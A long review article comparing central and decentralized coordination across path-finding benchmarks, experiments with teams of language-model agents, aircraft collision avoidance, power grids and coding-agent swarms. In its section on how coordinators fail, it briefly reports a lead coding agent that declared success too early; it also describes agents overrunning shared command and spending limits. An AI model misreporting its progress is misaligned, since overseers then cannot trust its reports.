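Multi-agent path finding tests these trade-offs with much larger teams. Each agent has a start and a goal on a grid and can move one cell or wait at each step. Two agents must never occupy the same cell or swap places. A central planner computes all the paths together, so any plan it finds is free of collisions. Learned policies choose each agent's next move from local information and sometimes messages.

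*POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for both approaches. Its simulator replaces colliding moves with waiting, so poor coordination appears as delay. On small puzzle maps with two to four agents, the central planner LaCAM solved every instance. The best learned method, SCRIMP, which relies on communication and a tie-breaking procedure, solved 85%. General-purpose learning methods solved 35% to 51%. Centralized training gave them no clear advantage: independent Q-learning solved 47%, while QMIX, which is trained centrally, solved 35%.

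In another version of the task, agents receive a new goal whenever they reach one, so the loss of speed can be measured. On the puzzle maps, the best decentralized method reached 27% fewer goals per step than the central planner RHCR. On larger city maps with 256 agents, it reached only 6% fewer.

He, Duhan and colleagues (2026) report the most recent results by team size in *PRIMAL3*. They ran 200 instances for each setting on grids of 32 by 32 cells. The table shows the share of instances in which every agent reached its goal within 512 steps.

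| Map | Agents | PRIMAL3 | LNS2, a central planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random obstacles | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| Random obstacles | 100 | 99% | 100% |
| Random obstacles | 200 | 95% | 100% |
| Random obstacles | 300 | 92% | 100% |
| Maze | 16 | 100% | Near 100% |
| Maze | 32 | 97.5% | Near 100% |
| Maze | 64 | 93.5% | Near 100% |
| Maze | 128 | About 50% | Higher than PRIMAL3 |

Even in the maze with 128 agents, nearly all agents arrived, and instances failed because a few remained blocked. PRIMAL3 passes every proposed move through a procedure that removes collisions, but He and colleagues point out that avoiding collisions at each step does not ensure progress, because agents can give way to each other indefinitely. To prevent this, the procedure gives higher priority to agents that have been travelling longer. Replacing it with a standard version that has no memory lowered the success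 rate in the maze with 64 agents from 93.5% to 88%.

PRIMAL3 is less decentralized than it may appear, because its procedure processes all agents' proposals in a single order of priority. If one component runs the procedure, it acts as a central coordinator, though agents could probably do the same by exchanging messages with their neighbours. The learned policies also depend on communication. In a version trained without expert guidance, removing communication between agents lowered success from 77% to 48%.

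As teams grow, their success rates also fall faster than individual agents get worse. He and colleagues increased the team from 1,000 to 10,000 agents at the same density. The success rate of HMAGAT, an earlier learned method, fell from 83.5% to 25%, which is close to what would happen if each agent had a constant failure risk of about 1 in 6,800. PRIMAL3 stayed between 95% and 99% and completed a single run with 100,000 agents.

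Central planners differ in how well they scale, so the choice of planner can matter more than whether planning is central. *Towards Information-Optimized Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) reports that CBS, which looks for the best possible plan, solved 100% of instances with 10 to 30 agents, 65% with 40 to 60 and none with 70 to 90. SCRIMP solved 77% of those largest instances. But LNS2, which accepts a good plan even if it isn't the best, easily handled 300 agents in the PRIMAL3 tests, where it had up to 30 seconds to plan. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a central search method failed completely with more than eight warehouse robots, while a policy trained with four robots still worked well with eight.

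The two approaches can also be combined. Agents following learned policies often get stuck moving back and forth between two cells. *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025) uses LaCAM to detect agents that return to a recent position without making progress, and overrides the learned policy for those agents. However, a robot that falls behind schedule can force a central planner to plan again, whereas a learned policy reacts to the new situation.

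When a limit must hold at every step, the most common loss for teams without a coordinator is task completion. They can stay safe if each agent enforces its share of a rule and the shares together guarantee the whole rule, but the agents then move more slowly and some may never arrive. Safety suffers mainly when agents rely on predictions of each other, as the drones with decentralized MPC did, or on learned estimates with no separate check. The loss depends heavily on how much room the agents have, ranging from small on open maps to severe in crowded mazes.

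## Experiments with teams of language-model agents

Language-model agents are seldom trained together, so a "centralized" team is one with a coordinator at run time, usually an orchestrator. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that an orchestrator's weaknesses become weaknesses of the whole team, because the other agents generally can't see the full task. The coordinator can also be an ordinary program that tracks the team's resource use and rejects any request that would exceed the limit.

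Most experiments count completed tasks. Only a few score a rule that several agents can break together, and their samples are small.

### Five ways to organize a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five architectures on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Two of the benchmarks, which a 2026 revision added, used only eight of the models, so there are 260 configurations in total. The architectures are:

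- a single agent
- an independent team, in which three agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them
- a centralized team, in which an orchestrator directs three agents for up to five rounds and reviews their results
- a decentralized team, in which three agents debate for three rounds and all exchange messages with each other
- a hybrid team, which has an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents

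The table gives the average share of tasks completed. The two-digit figures are calculated from published percentage changes.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | 0.55 | 0.631 | 0.609 |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | 0.56 | 0.621 | 0.664 |
| Web research | 0.318 | 0.21 | 0.319 | 0.347 |
| Crafting plans in Minecraft | 0.568 | 0.170 | 0.282 | 0.332 |
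| Software repair | 0.522 | 0.444 | 0.506 | 0.494 |

On the sixth benchmark, which consists of command-line tasks, a single agent scored 0.344, an independent team 0.350 and a centralized team 0.278.

Financial analysis suits a team because agents can study company filings, regulatory news and operations at the same time. Crafting does not suit a team. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the diorite and crafts the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to do the crafting and two more to unnecessary jobs, which were researching the recipe and checking an inventory that every agent could already see.

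Teams with an orchestrator and teams that debated performed similarly. In the table, they are never more than 5 points apart, and each is ahead on some benchmarks. Independent teams, whose members exchange no messages, had completion rates 5 to 16 points lower than debating teams. Communication therefore seems to matter more than having a coordinator, although debating teams also took more than twice as many turns. Some tasks limit the choice of architecture. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tests only the centralized architecture in customer service, because independent agents would each hold their own conversation with the customer.

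Kim and colleagues say they matched the architectures for computation at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, but the matching looks imperfect. Their settings allow a single agent 10 iterations, a decentralized team 27 and a centralized team 45. Centralized teams completed only a third as many tasks per 1,000 tokens as single agents, although their success rates were almost equal. Extra computation may therefore explain part of the gain in financial analysis, but it can't explain the loss in crafting. It hardly affects the comparison between centralized and decentralized teams, because the two took almost the same number of turns.

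These results all concern reward. The crafting task constrains the order of steps, but a single agent can satisfy those constraints alone. None of the benchmarks scores whether the agents stay within a limit they share.

### What error amplification measures

Kim and colleagues also estimated how errors spread through each kind of team.

| | One agent | Independent | Decentralized | Hybrid | Centralized |
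|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 44.3 | 27.7 |
| Overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 515% | 285% |
| Error amplification in the logs | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Average success | 0.466 | 0.370 | 0.477 | 0.452 | 0.463 |
| Failure rate relative to one agent | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.01 |

The 17.2 estimates, from the tokens in the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause as errors pass from one agent to the next. It does not mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often. A single agent already fails 53% of the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have a failure rate only 1.9 times as high. Each task also fails at most once, however many errors the logs contain, and a team can correct errors before it answers. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. The last row of the table, calculated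 from the average success rates, gives slightly lower values.

The breakdown by type of error better shows what an orchestrator adds. Agents left out information they needed in 24.1% of cases in independent teams, 11.2% in decentralized teams and 8.3% in centralized teams. They contradicted themselves in 16.8%, 11.5% and 9.1% of cases, respectively. Debate between equals thus achieved roughly 70% to 80% of the reduction that an orchestrator did. Hybrid teams, which combined debate with an orchestrator, misunderstood messages or clashed over tasks in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralized teams.

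These measurements are poor predictors of how well a new team will do. Kim and colleagues fitted a 20-parameter regression model that explains 37% of the variation in success under cross-validation (R² = 0.373). A version that includes only the language model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. Error amplification has no significant effect of its own (p = 0.66).

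Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The statistical support for this is weaker than they suggest. The interaction between the single agent's score and team size, which tests the claim, is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). The term they cite as robust shows only that tasks which are easy for one agent tend to be easy for a team. In office tasks, where a single agent scored 63%, a debate still added 3.5 points.

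The main experiments used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and weaker models from the same companies, all of which are now old. Kim and colleagues then tried GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3.0 models on web research. The regression model predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three newer models, but a centralized or decentralized team was best each time. With GPT-5.2, independent teams did worse than a single agent, but with both Gemini models they did better, so the ranking of architectures can change from one model to the next.

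### Between an orchestrator and free delegation

A team can also be partly centralized. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 settings with the same five agents and the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B. In the fully centralized setting, an orchestrator makes a plan, picks workers and reviews their results. In the fully decentralized setting, the agent holding the task decides whether to do it, split it or pass it on. In the 13 settings between them, a coordinator first divides the task into small or larger units, then sends each unit at random to the centralized or the decentralized system, with a probability that differs between settings.

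The table shows accuracy at the two extremes and at the best setting. The agents keep records of earlier questions, and one set of exam questions appears twice because Peng and colleagues tested it with two different sets of records.

| Questions | Fully centralized | Fully decentralized | Best setting | How the best setting works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, reasoning puzzles | 21.7% | 95.3% | 95.3% | Fully decentralized |
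| AIME, competition mathematics | 61.9% | 48.1% | 66.7% | Larger units, a fifth decentralized |
| MMLU-Pro, records from BBH | 66.2% | 84.1% | 85.6% | Small units, all decentralized |
| MMLU-Pro, records from MMLU-Pro | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | Tie: small units, half decentralized; larger units, almost none |
| RBench-T, graduate-level questions | 55.8% | 55.4% | 73.0% | Larger units, almost none decentralized |
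| SMFR, a further reasoning set | 24.3% | 4.2% | 41.1% | Small units, almost none decentralized |

No setting was best in all six cases. An intermediate setting came first in five of them, but this is weaker evidence for mixing than it seems, because 13 of the 15 settings are intermediate. With only two or three runs each, one of them is likely to come first partly by luck.

Dividing the task seems to matter more than which system handles the parts. On the reasoning puzzles, accuracy rose from 21.7% to 75.0% when the coordinator divided each question into units but still sent almost all of them to the orchestrator. Peng and colleagues caution that they cannot separate the effect of dividing the questions from changes in how the system carries out the work and combines the answers. The coordinator also remains in every intermediate setting, including those that send all units to the decentralized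 system.

The variance between runs was 1.1 to 4.0 times as high with larger units as with smaller ones, probably because larger units leave the receiving agents more decisions. This study also scores only correct answers, so it can't show how much a team with a shared limit can delegate.

### A shared budget

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested a shared budget by giving a planner, an executor and a verifier at most 20 commands between them to complete a workflow from TeamBench, a benchmark for teams with separate roles. All three agents used OpenAI's gpt-6-sol. Each arrangement had five runs.

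| Arrangement | Runs over budget | Commands issued |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57–72 |
| Agents can see the current total | 4 of 5 | Median 29 |
| A program refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | 20 in every run |
| Fixed quotas of 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 | At most 20 |

Showing the agents the total cut their spending by more than half but seldom kept them within budget. The simulated buildings that shared a power limit did much better when given information about the team's use. A likely reason is that the buildings' agents had learned to consume less as the price rose, whereas the language models only had an instruction to follow. Five runs is a small sample, but the difference between displaying the total and enforcing it is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.024).

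Enforcement did not reduce progress on the task. The average score for partial completion was 0.860 for ordinary teams, 0.874 when the program refused extra commands, and 0.960 with quotas. The last two scores are not quite comparable, because the quota version dropped a sign-off requirement that the program had imposed. As with the power quotas, a team with command quotas needs no central component at run time, but a designer has to guess in advance how many commands each role will need.

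In an earlier attempt by Heng, enforcement failed because the program tracked an internal ledger instead of the commands that the agents ran. Teams issued 22 to 67 commands despite a limit of 20, and the program made no difference to how many runs passed. Heng works at a company, Tote AI, and the experiments support the framework that the paper proposes, so independent replication would be valuable.

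In *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026), language-model agents also overspent money, releasing plans that exceeded a spending limit in 15% to 30% of cases. The overruns were small, and a verifier missed them because it checked each plan on the same sample of data used to tune it. A test on fresh data removed these overruns but also rejected most of the agents' plans, which left work unfinished. According to the paper, the price mechanism from reinforcement learning is hard to transfer because it requires many rounds of proposals and components that can re-optimize whenever the price changes.

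### Taking turns

The dining philosophers problem, a classic test from computer science, restricts who may act when, rather than limiting a sum as a budget does. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all of them pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, everyone holds one fork and no one can eat, which is called a deadlock.

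In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave the dining philosophers problem to teams of five identical language-model agents that could not communicate. The table shows the share of episodes counted as deadlocks, including those in which the philosophers had not eaten enough by the end.

| Model | All act at once | One acts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
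| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choices | 13% | 0% |

When all the agents acted at once, every model deadlocked more often than agents that chose at random, though for GPT-5.2 the difference could be due to chance. Identical agents in identical positions tend to make the same choice, and randomness breaks this symmetry. A fixed schedule also breaks it, as the shared clock did for the robots in the corridor. Claude and Grok still had trouble with a schedule because they waited too often.

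Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks.

| Change | Deadlocks | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds | 5% | 0.53 |
| Instruction to predict what neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to wait sometimes before taking a fork | 0% | 0.28 |
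| Rule that even-numbered agents take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left | 0% | 0.73 |

A single round of messages made no clear difference. All agents announce their plans at the same time, so none can adjust its announcement after reading the others. Further rounds let them decide who goes first. Three rounds removed the deadlocks and nearly quadrupled the number of meals, but required four to five times as many calls to the model. Letting the agents remember earlier steps had no detectable effect.

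The written rule did better than any amount of messaging. It needs no coordinator or communication at run time because a person has done the coordinating in advance, but each agent must know its own number. The rule also distributed meals less equally than any other condition in the table. Each change had only 20 episodes, except the single round of messages, which had 30. Zero deadlocks in 20 episodes is consistent with a true deadlock rate of up to 16%.

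Graph colouring poses a similar problem on larger networks. Each agent must pick a colour that differs from those of all its neighbours. *LoopBench* (2025) gives agents only local information and explains why identical agents can get stuck. If the agents in a ring can choose only red or blue and all start with red, every agent detects a conflict and switches to blue, which recreates the conflict. *AgentsNet* (2025) lets neighbours exchange messages and uses colouring to represent assigning different roles to connected agents.

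The number of colours determines how much coordination the agents need. An agent with more colours than neighbours can always find a free colour, so local choices are enough. *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (2026) points out that with only three colours, the agents have to coordinate across the whole network. Spare capacity can therefore replace coordination, as when a power limit is generous enough that every building stays within its quota.

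### Rules that neighbours cannot check

Checks between pairs of agents can miss a violation that involves the whole team. Heng tested this with agents that matched entries across several catalogues of concepts, where no agent saw all the catalogues. The rule was that two different entries in the same catalogue must never count as the same thing. For example, "paper" in catalogue A might match "article" in B, "article" might match "submission" in C, and "submission" might match "review" in A. Each match may look reasonable to the agents that made it, but together they equate "paper" with "review".

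The agents broke the rule in 9 of 40 tasks, and a check of each pair of catalogues detected none of the violations. A check of the whole network removed all nine but reduced the quality of the matches. Heng shows that one comparison for each independent loop in the network is enough, so this check does not have to examine every possible chain.

Discussion among agents also cannot supply information that none of them has. In another of Heng's experiments, a model had to identify the current version of a setting from a log. When the last event was hidden and three answers were possible, the model was right in 12 to 17 of 40 tasks, close to chance. Neither more reasoning, nor a second agent as a verifier, nor a vote among five answers helped significantly. Adding one sentence that stated the missing fact raised the score to 40 out of 40. Similarly, an orchestrator that receives only summaries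 cannot enforce a limit that depends on something the summaries omit.

### Faulty members and faulty messages

Two experiments on faults seem to reach opposite conclusions about hierarchy. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) introduced faulty agents into teams that used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Accuracy fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next. The paper attributes the smaller drop in hierarchical teams to a higher-level agent that receives several versions of the same answer and so can spot a bad one.

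In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed, delayed, shortened or altered the messages between agents without changing the agents themselves. They did this in more than 15,000 runs, which covered web tasks, software repair and office work. Flat teams still succeeded in 53.0% of these runs, sequential teams in 3.3% and hierarchical teams in 3.2%.

The teams in the two studies share names but have different structures. Zhou's hierarchical team has one supervisor and one worker, so the supervisor has no second answer to compare. The flat team has an extra route that carries the worker's evidence directly to the agent making the decision. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the point where the worker hands over its evidence, which is where the extra route helps. When Zhou and colleagues removed that message, the flat team's success rate was about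 66 points higher than the others'. When they removed an earlier message instead, the difference was less than one point. In both studies, a second source of the same information protected the team, and a designer can add one with or without a coordinator.

The near-total failure of the other two teams also reflects how Zhou and colleagues scored some tasks. The final answer had to rest on evidence that had reached the deciding agent, so a team could give the correct answer and still fail.

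About a fifth of the failures gave no immediate warning. Among failures caused by incomplete messages, the share was 76%, because the messages still looked normal to the agents that received them. This is especially dangerous for shared limits, since a message can lose the sentence that states the limit and still read like a complete instruction.

A weak agent can harm a team, just as a faulty one can. Kim and colleagues tested this on web research by mixing strong and weak models from the same company. Six mixed centralized teams scored 11 points lower on average than centralized teams with only the strong model, while six mixed decentralized teams scored 2 points higher than all-strong decentralized teams. These averages are rough because the paper reports two different scores for the all-strong Claude teams. In the centralized teams, weak workers under a strong orchestrator did more harm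 than a weak orchestrator with strong workers. The lowest score overall came from a team with no weak model, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro directed GPT-5, so a poor match between models may matter as much as a weak model.

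## Deployed systems with and without a central coordinator

Operators seldom run controlled comparisons, because they would have to build a second system, such as a power grid, without a coordinator. Deployed systems therefore give poor estimates of how much a coordinator helps. They give better evidence of how coordinators fail and what happens to the agents when they do, which the experiments mostly leave out.

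### Aircraft

Ground controllers are the central coordinator for air traffic. They watch every aircraft in their sector on radar and order changes of course or altitude to keep them apart. Airliners also carry a decentralized backup, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), for conflicts the controllers miss.

TCAS queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will reach its closest point of approach. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* gives the timing above 20,000 feet. The crew gets a warning 48 seconds before the closest approach and an order to climb or descend at 35 seconds. The aircraft should be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds of the order.

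The units on the two aircraft exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends. If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher transponder address switches. A fixed number breaks the tie, as it did for the dining philosophers, so the aircraft need no third party.

The *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022) estimates that these systems, known generally as ACAS, reduce collision risk by a factor of 25 if both aircraft carry one and both crews obey it. Such estimates come mostly from simulated encounters, and the estimated risk is often higher when the simulation includes sensor errors and differences in how pilots respond. A newer family of systems, ACAS X, chooses its orders by optimization instead of fixed rules. In studies, it had a 59% lower collision risk than TCAS and gave 25% fewer unnecessary alerts.

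These figures compare flying with and without the onboard layer, or two versions of that layer. They do not measure how aircraft would manage without controllers, because busy airspace always has controllers.

### Two plans for one conflict

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing freighter collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. The FAA's reconstruction of the last 43 seconds shows two coordination systems working against each other.

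| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | Controller orders a descent | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders a climb, but the crew follows the controller | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew obeys |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports its descent, but the controller is busy at another screen |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
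| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

Either plan would probably have kept the aircraft apart. The controller's plan was for the Tupolev to descend while the Boeing stayed level, and the TCAS plan was for the Tupolev to climb while the Boeing descended. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both descended. The robots in the corridor would collide in the same way if each followed a different safe plan.

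The Tupolev's copilot objected twice that TCAS was ordering a climb. But both crews were following their own procedures. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an addition, while the Boeing's operator gave TCAS priority. The German accident investigators (BFU) found in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

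The controller could not have noticed the contradiction. He was working alone and kept moving to a second screen, ten feet away, to handle a late arrival. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and main telephone line, and the backup line was programmed incorrectly. A controller in Karlsruhe received a conflict alert and phoned three times but could not get through. The Zurich controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right, at two o'clock, when it was coming from the left. He did not know about the TCAS orders because the Boeing's crew reported its descent only after 23 seconds, while he was busy on another radio channel.

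Under international rules, the onboard system's order now takes precedence over the controller's. *ACAS*, a guide for controllers, explains that the onboard system has more accurate and current information. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists TCAS version 7.1 and one branch of ACAS X as the only systems mandated in Europe. Version 7.1 is better than earlier versions at reversing one aircraft's order when the other aircraft is not following its own. This would have mattered over Überlingen, where the Boeing's system kept ordering it down towards an aircraft that was also descending.

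### Power grids

A power grid has to match generation to consumption at every moment. If generation falls short, all the generators on the grid slow down slightly, and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its standard value (50 hertz in Europe). Every power station can measure this drop locally, so the frequency serves much the same purpose as the common price in the smart-grid experiments, but without any messages.

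Suppose a 50-hertz grid loses 600 megawatts of generation, and each of the three remaining stations automatically adds 1,000 megawatts for every hertz that the frequency falls. Within seconds, and without a coordinator, the frequency settles at 49.8 hertz, where each station supplies an extra 200 megawatts. The stations cannot restore it to 50 hertz under the same rule, because each would withdraw its extra power as the frequency rose.

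If the stations instead kept raising their output until the error disappeared, they would work against each other, because no two meters give exactly the same reading. If one station reads 50.00 hertz when another reads 49.99, the second keeps raising its output and the first keeps lowering its own, until one of them reaches its limit. Grid operators avoid this by having a central controller remove the remaining error. Over the following minutes, it raises the stations' targets by 600 megawatts in total, choosing which stations supply the extra power. This frees the automatic response for the next disturbance.

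Great Britain's grid needed both its local automatic controls and its central control room on 9 August 2019, when it lost several power sources within seconds of a lightning strike. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz despite the automatic response, and local relays cut off about a million customers to stop it falling further. The control room then ordered more generation and restored the normal frequency in about five minutes. A single event can't show how much worse either layer would have done alone, but no control room could have issued orders fast enough to replace the relays.

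A power grid's frequency shows whether total supply matches total demand, but it doesn't show which power line is close to overheating. Keeping individual lines within their limits therefore depends much more on central planning than balancing supply and demand does.

### Warehouses

In large warehouses, central software typically assigns jobs and manages traffic, while each robot's own sensors stop it if something is in the way. When Amazon deployed its millionth robot in 2025, it announced DeepFleet, a new model for coordinating the fleet, and said the model would improve the robots' travel time by 10%. This improvement is relative to Amazon's existing operation, so it measures the value of a better coordinator. The value of having one at all could be much larger or smaller.

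The closest estimate of what a warehouse would lose without a central coordinator comes from the path-finding simulations, where the best decentralized method lost far less throughput on city maps than on small puzzle maps. A real warehouse differs from both kinds of map, and its operator can change the floor plan to suit the traffic.

### Coding agents that share a codebase

When language-model agents write a program together, the constraint is that their combined changes must work. Each agent normally edits its own copy of the code and then merges its changes into a common version, usually with git. If two agents have changed the same lines, git reports a merge conflict, which somebody has to resolve. Changes can also merge without a conflict and still break the program.

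Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, began with agents of equal rank. Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* how they claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock meant to prevent simultaneous edits. Agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it or edited the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then removed the lock and rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This worked more reliably, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard problems.

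Anthropic had better results without an orchestrator. Its researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they produced 100,000 lines in two weeks for just under $20,000, and that the result can compile Linux. According to Willison (2026), in *22nd February 2026*, compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

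Carlini's agents also used locks, but with a separate small file for each task. If two agents claimed the same task, git forced the second agent to choose a different one. Cursor's agents all needed the same file, which may explain why they spent most of their time waiting. The models also differed, so we can't tell from the two reports which kind of lock is better.

The compiler team ran into trouble when the agents could no longer divide the work. Early on, there were hundreds of failing tests, and each agent could fix a different one. But compiling Linux was a single task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with the agents' compiler. Each agent then found bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed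 together, so the agents also had to search for those pairs.

Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests to block changes that broke existing code. These tests served as a central coordinator, although they didn't assign work. Carlini did much of the remaining coordination in advance by designing the tests.

*Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) shows that locks alone do not stop agents from repeating finished work. In simulations with 32 simple scripted agents and no central server, 78% of completed work repeated a task that an agent had already finished. Locks lowered this only to 64%, because they stop two agents from doing a task at the same time but not one after the other. Adding a shared record of finished tasks lowered it to zero, and the team completed 8.0 different tasks per round instead of 2.3. Carlini's test suite probably worked as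 this kind of record, since agents have no reason to keep working on a test that already passes. The percentages may not carry over to language models working on real code.

### Planners and an accepted error rate

Cursor's next designs separated planning from coding. Planners divided the project into tasks, and each worker completed one task without communicating with other workers. In an experiment that Fortune (2026) reported in January, hundreds of agents organized this way wrote over a million lines of a web browser in about a week.

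Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports that when Cursor required every change to be completely correct before it entered the shared version, one small error could halt the whole team, as many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor dropped the requirement and accepted a small, steady rate of errors, and Lin suggests having an agent clean up a copy of the code before each release. This approach replaces a constraint on each change with one on the average error rate, plus a check before release, when errors start to matter. It works for code because a later change can repair an error.

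Large teams of agents have since done commercial work. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, 64 copies of an early Claude Fable 5 did most of the rewriting of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, in a different programming language. The job took 11 days and cost about $165,000.

### Testing the coordination of coding agents

The companies' reports have no comparison groups, but two experiments from late 2026 supply some of the missing comparisons. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents separate requests that affected the same code. Some requests were complementary, so the two changes had to fit together. Others were contradictory: each agent's obvious solution would break the other's, although a joint solution existed. The table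 shows how often the final code satisfied both requests.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 4.8, contradictory | Claude Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent has both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Orchestrator delegates to two agents | 58% | 77% | 46% | 59% |
| Second agent starts when the first has finished | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
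| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Parallel, aware of each other | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Parallel, free messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Parallel, messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
| Parallel, messages and the other's full request | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |

The figures for open models average six combinations of model and software.

Opus did 46 percentage points worse on contradictory requests when agents worked in parallel without coordination. An orchestrator recovered nearly all of this loss, but so did taking turns, which used about a quarter fewer tokens. With the open models, taking turns did clearly better than an orchestrator. Taking turns works like the shared clock in the corridor and also makes agents wait, which is bearable with two agents but unworkable with a hundred.

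Messages alone helped little, but agents that received the other agent's full request did almost as well as an orchestrated team. Agents in the ordinary message conditions could have sent each other that information. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents usually discussed the right subjects but read messages too late or failed to carry out a design they had agreed on.

More information could also do harm. Agents taking turns overwrote their predecessor's work in 30% of handovers when they could see the history of earlier edits, compared with 15% when they could not. They often mistook the other agent's code for a failed attempt at their own task.

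Local tests did not make up for the lack of coordination. When each parallel agent could run the tests for its own request, only 38% of contradictory pairs succeeded with Opus, compared with 98% for a single agent with both sets of tests. In 58% of the parallel failures on contradictory requests, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of combining the two passed both sets of tests.

Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, compared warning agents about conflicts with preventing conflicts through a plan. In one test, an agent changed an invoice field from dollars to cents and renamed it, while a second agent wrote code that used the old field. The changes merged without a conflict, but the program was wrong. With Opus 4.8, all 15 runs without coordination failed, as did all 15 runs in which the second agent was warned that a teammate might be editing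 the file. All 15 runs succeeded when a planner told the second agent in advance exactly what would change and merged the changes in the right order.

The comparison favours the plan because the warning was vague and the plan was specific. Muku acknowledges that the test does not separate the effect of timing from that of content. His scripted simulations isolate timing better. In them, warnings worked when one agent's task followed another's, but when agents worked at the same time, the warning arrived after the conflicting edit. The planner also depended on people declaring beforehand which files each task would touch, which is easier for a change to a field name than for building a new web browser.

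### How coordinators fail

Cursor's experience shows how easily a coordinator becomes overloaded. In one design, a single lead agent planned the work, assigned it, reviewed it, merged it and decided when the project was finished. It began to pause at random, do the work itself and declare success too early. In another, every change had to pass through an "integrator" agent that controlled quality and resolved conflicts. The integrator delayed hundreds of workers, so Cursor removed it and let them handle conflicts themselves.

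Dividing the planning among several agents relieves the overload, but the planners can contradict each other. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes two planners building the same feature in different ways, and others undoing each other's changes. When Cursor's older system tried to rebuild the database program SQLite with the model Grok 4.5, it produced three packages for the same database language and more than 70,000 merge conflicts within two hours. A newer version had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

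In the newer version, planners record design decisions in shared documents, and only one planner may decide each question. A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts because workers tended to overwrite each other's changes or abandon their own. This partly reverses the earlier decision to leave conflicts to the workers, although the neutral agent steps in only during conflicts and does not have to approve every change.

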